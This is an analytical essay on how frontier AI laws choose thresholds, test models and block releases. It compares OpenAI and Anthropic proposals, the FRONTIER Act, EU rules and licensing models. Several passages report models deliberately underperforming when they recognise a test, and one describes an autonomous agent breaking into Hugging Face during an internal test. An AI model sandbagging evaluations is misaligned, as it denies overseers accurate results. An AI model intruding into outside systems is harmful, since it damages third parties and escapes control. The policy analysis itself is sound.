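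Kaplan welcomed the data but objected that reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss. His figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare.

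### How a capability test works

A law can name the capabilities themselves instead of relying on proxies, as a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence does. Someone then has to make several decisions about how to test models for those capabilities.

Testers first define a threat by specifying who wants to do harm, what resources they have and what harm they intend. A typical threat is a person with basic scientific training who tries to make a known biological weapon.

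Testers next need a task. They can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they use a safer substitute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack. In cybersecurity, the substitute can be much closer to a real attack. AISI, for example, has a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over.

The testers also need a baseline, because a novice might succeed without the model. In the Forum's example, some participants have access to the model and others don't, and the difference between their success rates is the model's contribution, or uplift. The result can depend on the baseline. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A comparison with last month's best model would show much less uplift, and successive models could then each add a little help without any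 of them reaching the threshold.

A pass mark turns the measurement into a decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials for which Anthropic set a mark of twofold uplift in advance. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so nobody can say whether Opus 4.5 was really below the mark.

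Finally, testers should leave a margin for skill they didn't see. On AISI's 32-step network, giving models 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved their performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on a small budget may succeed for an attacker who spends more. The rule therefore has to specify the token budget, and it should set the pass mark below the level at which the danger begins. OpenAI and Anthropic have both left such a margin for biology. OpenAI, for example, applied its stricter safeguards to GPT-5 while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

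A test with a safety margin will cover some models that pose little danger. On a test of practical virology problems, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. But Anterola and colleagues treat a biological attack as a chain of stages, where the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Once a model makes success at the planning stage nearly certain, better planning advice adds almost nothing to the overall chance while the later, physical stages remain hard. Measured uplift over the whole chain remains low and uncertain. Anterola and colleagues warn that AI design tools and laboratory automation are making the later stages easier too.

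A model can also become too capable for a test to measure accurately. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, estimates the length of software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of METR's hardest problems, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. Under a law with a 24-hour threshold, regulators could not have determined from this estimate whether the model was covered.

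### When a model knows it is in a test

These errors are worse if the model behaves differently when tested. Recent models often recognise tests, and one that does may deliberately perform badly. Anterola and colleagues raise this possibility for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic judged slightly less helpful than its predecessor in the biological trials. The published results do not show whether the drop came from a real loss of ability, chance in a small sample or deliberate underperformance.

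The same uncertainty applies when scores improve. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, but Kaplan cautioned that greater awareness of testing complicates the comparison.

A model that performs below its ability in a capability test can escape a law that uses the test as its trigger. Training compute avoids this problem, because a model's behavior in a test doesn't change how many operations were used to train it. This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold as a backstop, even though compute measures the danger less directly.

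Outsiders often cannot judge how serious the problem is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal tests. Government test results aren't necessarily public either. For example, the tests under the June 2026 order are classified.

### Companies set different thresholds

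Companies set many of the capability thresholds now in use themselves. These thresholds matter legally because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, SB 53 penalises a developer for violating its own safety framework rather than a common standard. The table compares the thresholds they found in mid-2026.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None | "High" if a model automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws; "Critical" above that | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
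| Biological weapons, lower level | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help to novices in making known threats | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Biological weapons, upper level | Significant help to expert-backed teams towards damage far beyond COVID-19 | Helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the complete work alone | None |

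OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. To apply Google DeepMind's, an assessor has to know who will have access to the model. Anterola and colleagues try to translate between the two by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. They estimate that offering a model like Mythos Preview to any paying customer would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what open sale would give them. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves and set the benefit to defenders at zero, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. But because the harm depends on how much access attackers get, a threshold based on harm is hard to apply before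 the developer has decided how to release a model.

Two releases in April 2026 show the practical effect of formal thresholds. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in two of ten attempts, according to OpenAI's own report. OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a programme of restricted access. Mythos Preview did better but met no formal threshold, because Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds two months earlier. Anthropic still withheld the model, and in that respect was more cautious than OpenAI. But Anthropic could have decided otherwise, whereas OpenAI was following a commitment it had made in advance.

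Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that stricter safeguards begin when a model's rate of full success on this network is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. To guard against flukes, they apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval. For two successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. But with the method they name, one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero, so a single lucky run would trigger the rule. A regulator who wanted protection against that would have to require a higher rate.

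The companies' wording for the lower biological level is more alike, but Anthropic has said that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its own lower threshold. It added that the upper threshold, read literally, would already cover many models, and that it expects to revise the text. Agreement on wording is of little use unless the companies also agree on a test.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues found a possible common threshold, which is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. That would fit 15 months of ordinary progress into three. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a METR investigation, which estimated Anthropic's recent progress at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. This is well short of fivefold, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the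 same report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the company's own threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

Such a rule would also need a reliable way to detect a break in the trend. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and could detect a doubling of speed within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. A regulator could use such a method to decide when to open an inquiry, but could hardly rely on it to stop a company's research.

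### Measuring the company

Thresholds based on revenue or spending avoid most of these problems, since accountants already measure both and a model cannot influence the measurement. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's billion-dollar threshold applies to research spending.

These sums are a poor measure of danger, and a fixed sum misses a growing number of dangerous models each year as they become cheaper to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with sixfold annual gains in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training to a given capability nearly eightfold a year, so a billion-dollar training run would cost about $130 million a year later. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold would become outdated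 more slowly for companies that keep spending, because it counts the whole research budget rather than one training run.

Counting all of a company's research compute also captures the many experiments that are not part of training the model it releases. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If AI systems double the labour and the compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.46. If the compute doubles too, progress doubles. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours rules on a company's research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but if compute limits the speed of automated research, a regulator concerned about such research should look at all of the company's chips.

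### Measuring distance from the frontier

A relative trigger covers the best models and those close behind them, whatever they cost to build. Lawmakers do not have to amend it as methods improve. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is partly relative.

Regulators would need a common scale of capability to measure precisely how far a model is behind the leader. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was about four months behind the first. A rule that covered every model within six months of the leader would have included all ten.

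Capability scores are too imprecise for a law to rely on a narrow margin. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its capabilities index, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a law covered models within three points of the best, lawyers could argue about almost any model near the boundary. Lewis (2026) argues more fundamentally in *General capability* that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so a gap of three points has no fixed meaning.

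A single score can also hide a specialised danger, because a model that is unremarkable overall could be exceptional at designing viruses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted and worse on a test that involved images.

The larger weakness of a purely relative rule is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. A model that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so after a competitor's breakthrough overtakes it, but its developer's duties would lapse. The rule may also use the wrong reference point, because the most capable models are often ones that laboratories have not released and outside testers have never seen.

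### Combining triggers

Most laws use more than one trigger because each fails in different ways, and which models a law covers depends partly on whether it joins the triggers with "and" or "or". SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, changed from "or" to "and". According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the version that the state senate passed in May covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or if its developer used enough compute that the model could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test set a fixed level of capability, so it would still have covered a model that reached that level with less compute because of better training methods. But it would also have covered more developers every year as that level became cheaper to reach.

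The first version of the bill risked covering too many models in the long run. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the second test and added a cost condition, which risked eventually covering too few. A model now had to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. If computing gets 1.3 times cheaper each year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $59 million two years later and fall outside the law, even though the model's abilities would be the same.

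The EU chose a looser combination. Its law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria that include test results and the number of users. This discretion suits a technology whose costs change so quickly, though it makes the law harder for developers to predict. The arrangement fits Ansari's view that compute works as a first screen but not as a complete system. An inexpensive compute count identifies models worth examining, and closer tests determine which duties follow. The screening threshold must be low enough to include efficient models, so many harmless models will also be tested.

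Whoever sets the threshold also needs to be able to change it. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In the United States, an agency can usually change a definition faster than Congress can, but *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that recent court decisions have made it harder for agencies to do so. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute as they used to, and they may require explicit permission from Congress for decisions of major importance. An agency that wants to lower a threshold tenfold will have a stronger legal case if the statute expressly allows it.

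## Mandatory testing and the power to block a release

In the United States, developers that cross a threshold so far only have to publish documents and report accidents, and no state's frontier AI law lets an official block a model's release. Several proposals from 2026 would add mandatory testing, and some would add a power to block a release.

### Laws that compel disclosure

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) notes that it protects whistleblowers who disclose safety concerns. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

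New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and incident reports from developers above the same compute threshold, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, which no other state does.

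The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its safeguards, not whether they are adequate. SB 53 has the same weakness, because a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could violate. The penalties are also small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is 0.01% of a year's revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion.

The European Union requires more. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk (presumed if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP) must test it, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU includes societal risks such as large-scale manipulation, while American bills cover only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and,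 in most cases, loss of control.

These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million. The European rules mainly require testing and disclosure, and developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. But Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that refuses risks the same fine.

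### Voluntary tests and a draft statute in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on companies' consent. The June 2 executive order lets developers choose whether to give the government 30 days of early access to a covered model, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that officials gain no authority to approve or block a launch.

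A month's notice still has some value, because officials who learn that a model can break into a widely used program can warn the program's makers to repair it. But officials get no notice if the developer declines to give it. The order also covers only cyber skills, so a model whose only serious danger is biological falls outside the scheme.

The administration's other voluntary scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, apparently the commitment that AI companies signed there on September 29. In early December, officials agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on dates for carrying it out. According to Head Topics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants*, by December 31, 2026, the companies are to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected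 ways. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of each board should have met to review compliance. Tam lists the accord among voluntary safeguards, and the companies undertook only to "aim" for the board meetings, although Head Topics calls the measures "mandated".

Congress has come closer to imposing requirements. On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to audits by independent organisations under the Commerce Department's oversight. In return, for three years federal law would have overridden (preempted) state laws on how companies build AI models, though states could still have regulated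 how people use AI.

That exchange made the draft bipartisan. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that overrode state laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos Preview's cyber skills had persuaded her to support such a bill. The two later split the draft into separate bills. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, which would let the Commerce Department stop a model in an emergency.

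### Two company plans, clause by clause

Two frontier developers published their own plans in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared on June 2, would give the central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with their developers. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, the detailed version of the proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay.

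| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no figure | Developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Dangers | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; automated AI research | Cyberattack; biological weapons; loss of control; automated AI research |
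| Who tests | The developer, then CAISI before public release | The developer, with regular reviews by an independent evaluator |
| If outside testers run short of time | The developer may release the model without penalty | The agency may treat this as a violation |
| Power over a release | None; CAISI recommends changes | A choice of fines, bans on further releases and limits on models already in use |
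| Internal use | Periodic assessments by certified outsiders | Risk reports every six months, which include internal models substantially riskier than those on offer to customers |
| State laws | Congress overrides those that address the same risks | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as this plan |

The plans differ most sharply over what happens when testing runs late. OpenAI wants a deadline in the statute so that a slow or understaffed agency cannot hold up a product. If CAISI misses the deadline, the release goes ahead, so a shortage of testers would weaken the rule. Under Anthropic's plan, the same shortage would make the rule stricter, because an evaluator's lack of time or access is a reason for the agency to act.

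Anthropic lists four violations that could justify action. A developer may have failed to complete or publish the required reports, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a stake in the result, or given the evaluator too little time or access. Fourth, the developer or the evaluator may have found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards working. The agency could then seek a fine or bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict a model that customers already use.

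Anthropic suggests several limits that legislators could combine to keep the agency from overreaching. They could require the agency to sue and persuade a judge before acting, though it could impose a temporary measure first if a catastrophe were imminent. They could require it to treat equally capable models the same way. They could also let it act only on the four listed violations, and not on its own estimate of the risk.

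### One model under both plans

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its engineers start using the model in January, and the company wants to sell access from June 1. The model can break into well-defended corporate networks without human help. Suppose also that both plans are law and that OpenAI's undefined threshold covers the model.

Under OpenAI's plan, only a public release triggers a CAISI evaluation, so the months of internal use do not. A periodic assessment might cover the model earlier, since OpenAI wants certified outsiders to examine highly capable internal deployments. In April the company submits the model. CAISI finds that the model can carry out the attacks and recommends selling it only to vetted security firms. The company disagrees, publishes the findings with its response, and opens sales to everyone on June 1 without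 breaking any rule. If CAISI had missed its deadline, the company could still have released the model on June 1, with no finished evaluation to respond to.

Under Anthropic's plan, the company tests the model for all four dangers and publishes the results in a system card at release. An independent evaluator can see the unredacted reports and try the company's most capable models. But the evaluator's published review covers the company's latest risk report, which comes out only every six months. If reports come out in March and September, a model released in June may be on sale for three months before any outsider publishes a judgement of a report that covers it. If the evaluator then finds a significant risk, the agency can seek a fine, a ban on the company's next release or, in an extreme case, limits on the model already on sale.

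Anthropic's plan is stronger after a release than before it. It can block a launch when the company already has an uncorrected violation, but a company without one could release a dangerous model before the independent review. A legislature could close most of this gap by requiring that review before general release, as OpenAI's plan does with CAISI's evaluation.

Suppose instead that the evaluator considers the model safe, but government specialists using classified tests conclude that it could shut down a power grid. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could only warn the company. Under Anthropic's, if the legislature had adopted the limit to listed violations, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could not act merely because a competent evaluator was wrong. Secret intelligence about attackers and targets is the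 main thing a government can add to a company's own tests, so this limit gives up much of the benefit of involving the government.

### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would let officials act on their own findings only in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developers, all of which have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also need a safety framework and an annual audit of whether they followed it. Developers in the top tier, which starts at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue over the same period, would have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

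In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. A verifier therefore has to estimate the value of, say, faster drug discovery and weigh it against a small chance of a pandemic. This is harder than a compliance audit, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

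A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Civil penalties for a single continuing violation could reach $10 million a day, or $900 million if a company defied a 90-day order for its full term. Wilful defiance would also be a crime.

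Whether a court upholds an order may depend on how the judge reads the word "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that helps novices design viruses arguably poses a present risk for as long as it is on sale, even if no attack is planned. A judge who followed the definition literally could therefore uphold an order against it, while one who gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning might want evidence that an attack was close.

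Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan moved in this direction on November 19, outlining revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, but she hadn't released the revised text by the end of the month. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

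Anthropic has offered Congress its own bill, which Politico revealed on October 16. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model. No other department or agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

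An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill represents the June framework, but the bill's reported power to block a release is narrower. Under the framework, the agency could seek a remedy for a significant risk, and the risk had to be imminent only if the agency wanted to act before a court had ruled. A company that skipped its independent evaluation could also have lost the right to release its next model. The reported bill allows a block only if the risk is imminent, and a company that skipped the evaluation would presumably face other penalties. The listed grounds for a block do not include automated AI research, one of the four dangers in the framework.

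Anthropic's bill and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures for deaths and damage, but they differ on when a court gets involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary issues an order and a court reviews it later, while Anthropic's bill would require the Secretary to persuade a judge first. If a model is already attacking other people's computers, it may do more damage during the hours spent on a court filing. But requiring a judge's approval gives some protection against an official who wants to punish a company for unrelated reasons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier laboratories had gone, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

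### Who would do the testing

All these plans assume that somebody can carry out the tests. Khan (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's plan also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that much of what the tests require does not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress in automated AI research, and she considers even the methods for cyber and biological risks unsettled. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

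OpenAI proposes building in stages, with compulsory evaluation only after CAISI has the expertise and staff. This is sensible for the tests but risky if combined with preemption. Khan warns that Congress could preempt state laws immediately and then wait years for federal tests to replace them. Trahan's November revisions would largely remove this danger by preserving state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Congress could also begin with tests for cyberattack capabilities, where AISI's simulated networks already give usable results, and add other dangers as tests for them improve.

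Qualified testers are scarcer than computing power. Khan notes that evaluations need relatively little computing power, but specialists are expensive because AI companies also want to hire them. By her reading, the Great American AI Act draft would provide roughly $100 million a year, which would have to pay for both specialists and secure computing facilities. Most people with the right experience have worked at a frontier developer and may hope to return to one. She recommends cooling-off periods and rules against officials judging their former employers.

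OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act would deal with the shortage by certifying private assessors. Khan doubts this is the quickest way. Governments usually hire private assessors when officials have too many assessments to do themselves, but she counts only about five frontier developers. A government team could start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies it examined. If the team still fell behind, she would rather give it a short extension than grant permission automatically, as OpenAI proposes, which would weaken the rule most when the agency was busiest.

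Fees also create a problem that Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping", in which a company that can choose its evaluator may pick the least demanding one. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. The October bill, by contrast, would reportedly let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes this as a conflict of interest. The condition prevents developers from paying for a favorable result, but evaluators who want to be hired again still have a reason to be lenient.

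Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Fathom argues that verifiers competing under this threat will improve their methods faster than a legislature could rewrite a statute. The threat works best when failures are visible and fairly common, but the failures that matter here are rare catastrophes, and a lenient verifier might collect fees for years before one exposed it. Random assignment addresses the conflict of interest directly, without waiting for a disaster.

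### Companies that help write their own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote two of these plans and would have to obey them. Both companies also helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to the journalist Rebecca Kern, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, so she expects a similar federal law to meet less resistance from the industry. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents it as an advantage that states agree on safeguards first and Washington then builds a national standard. Lehane, who is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls this "reverse federalism".

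Critics suspect that the companies want either weak rules that cost them little or strict rules that keep out smaller rivals. Khan finds some support for each suspicion in OpenAI's plan. The plan defines safety as preventing catastrophes, which she thinks is defensible but also convenient, since it leaves out privacy, fraud and other everyday harms that make regulation costly for a business with many customers. Because the threshold is undefined, nobody can tell whether the cost of audits and evaluations would fall only on the largest companies or also on a start-up about to join them.

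Self-interest does not make a clause wrong, and the companies know more than most legislators about how to test a model. Anthropic's 10²⁵ threshold would cover more of its own models than the FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶. Readers can more usefully check whether a company keeps to its position when the details begin to bind it. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The October bill would override certain state laws, but its power to block a release appears weaker than the one in that framework, so the bill's case for preemption is doubtful by Anthropic's own standard.

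There is also some evidence that Anthropic has slowed a rival proposal. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl report based on unnamed sources, wrote that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to introducing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with the company put their agreement on hold. Newsquawk presented the dispute as a choice between the transparency rules that industry prefers and a regulator with a standing power to intervene. Even if the report is accurate, Anthropic may have had good reasons to object to the draft.

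### Models that never leave the company

A case from July 2026 shows how much a rule's wording matters when only the developer uses a model. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was using an unreleased model in an internal test of its hacking skills.

Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would not cover the Hugging Face breach, which involved a system not offered to others and happened during structured testing.

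The FRONTIER Act deals with internal use more directly. Large developers would have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and report catastrophic risks from that use. Emergency orders could stop internal use or development as well as release. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the act.

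Officials would still have to find out about a dangerous internal model in time. A top-tier developer's verifier could demand records at any time, but a smaller frontier developer would face only an annual audit and its own duty to report. OpenAI's periodic assessments and Anthropic's six-monthly reports leave similar gaps, during which a company could train a model and start using it. Even a prompt report might come too late, because the agent broke into Hugging Face during the kind of test that is supposed to reveal the danger.

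## Licences to train and bans on named capabilities

If officials can only block models, they have to find the dangerous ones in time. A licence requirement shifts that work to the developer by making it illegal to train or release a model without the government's permission. Under a ban on a named capability, the developer cannot apply for permission at all.

A licence and a power to block differ most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose developers submit 20 models, and officials find 12 safe and 2 dangerous but cannot decide about the other 6. If the government has to prove danger before it can block a release, 18 models go on sale. If developers have to prove safety to get a licence, only 12 do, and the 6 undecided models are held back whether or not they are dangerous.

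### What the licence covers

A legislature can require a licence for the developer, the training run or the release. When a company applies for a developer or training-run licence, the model does not exist yet, so the regulator has to judge the application on other evidence.

| Licence for | Evidence available when the company applies | What the regulator cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Security audits, staff vetting, safety procedures, past incidents | What the company will build |
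| The training run | Planned compute and data, results from smaller and earlier models, security plans, conditions for stopping | What the finished model can do |
| The release | Tests of the finished model and its safeguards | What users will discover or build with it |

A developer licence, like a bank's charter, covers the whole company. The regulator can inspect the company's security and study its record before the company designs its next model. But revoking the licence would stop every project there, so officials may hesitate to do it unless there is a scandal. They would also need smaller penalties that they were willing to use.

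A licence for a training run depends on a forecast of the model's capabilities. The developer can train much smaller models by the same method and extrapolate from them, or cite the test results of its previous model. Such forecasts are much less reliable for particular skills than for a model's overall error rate.

The regulator can rely less on forecasts by approving the training run in steps. A company that wants to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP might get permission for the first quarter of that and have to test the partly trained model before continuing. A model that has only been pre-trained has not learned to follow instructions or use tools, so testers would underestimate its capabilities unless they first gave it some post-training. The licence could also forbid employees to use the model until it had passed its final tests, which would control internal deployment more tightly than requiring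 a report every six months.

A release licence can draw on much better evidence than a training licence, because testers can examine the finished model. By then, however, thieves may have copied the weights, and the company's own staff may have used the model for months.

### The comparison with medicines

Proposals for an "FDA for AI" are modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it. The company has to produce the evidence. After laboratory and animal studies, it usually gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers, then to up to several hundred patients, and finally to hundreds or thousands. It moves to the next stage only if the previous one went well enough. The agency then decides whether the drug is safe and effective for a stated use.

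The agency can also withdraw its approval, though not always quickly. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the agency did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the FDA's approval system would suit frontier AI badly. They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases its permission at least partly on the results.

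One of their reasons is that the product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed substance at a stated dose, whereas developers adjust their models almost weekly and customers connect them to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes need new approval. The work is also spread among the developer, the cloud provider, the business that builds a product on the model and the user, so it is not obvious who should apply.

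Carpenter and Ezell also point to what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put a probability on the harm. Drug trials can at least put limits on a probability. If n patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate p is below the value at which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this value is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, which may be good enough for a medicine that saves lives.

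The same calculation is much less reassuring for a model. A million test sessions without a serious failure would suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million. If customers then ran a billion sessions a week, there could still be up to 3,000 serious failures in that time. The formula also holds only if the tests resemble later use. That may not be true, because attackers search for the rare request that gets past the safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

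Finally, the risks can spread beyond a model's users. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and volunteers in a trial have agreed to the risk, but a virus designed with a model's help could kill people who had never used the model. Starting with a small trial also limits the danger much less for an AI agent than for a drug, as OpenAI found when an agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so the trial itself would need strong containment.

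The comparison with medicines supports licensing releases better than it supports licensing training. A chemist can usually make a new molecule in the laboratory without asking the FDA, but a company has to consult the agency before testing it on people. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for a licence to train. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs a permit to build a reactor, based on a preliminary design, and a separate licence to operate it.

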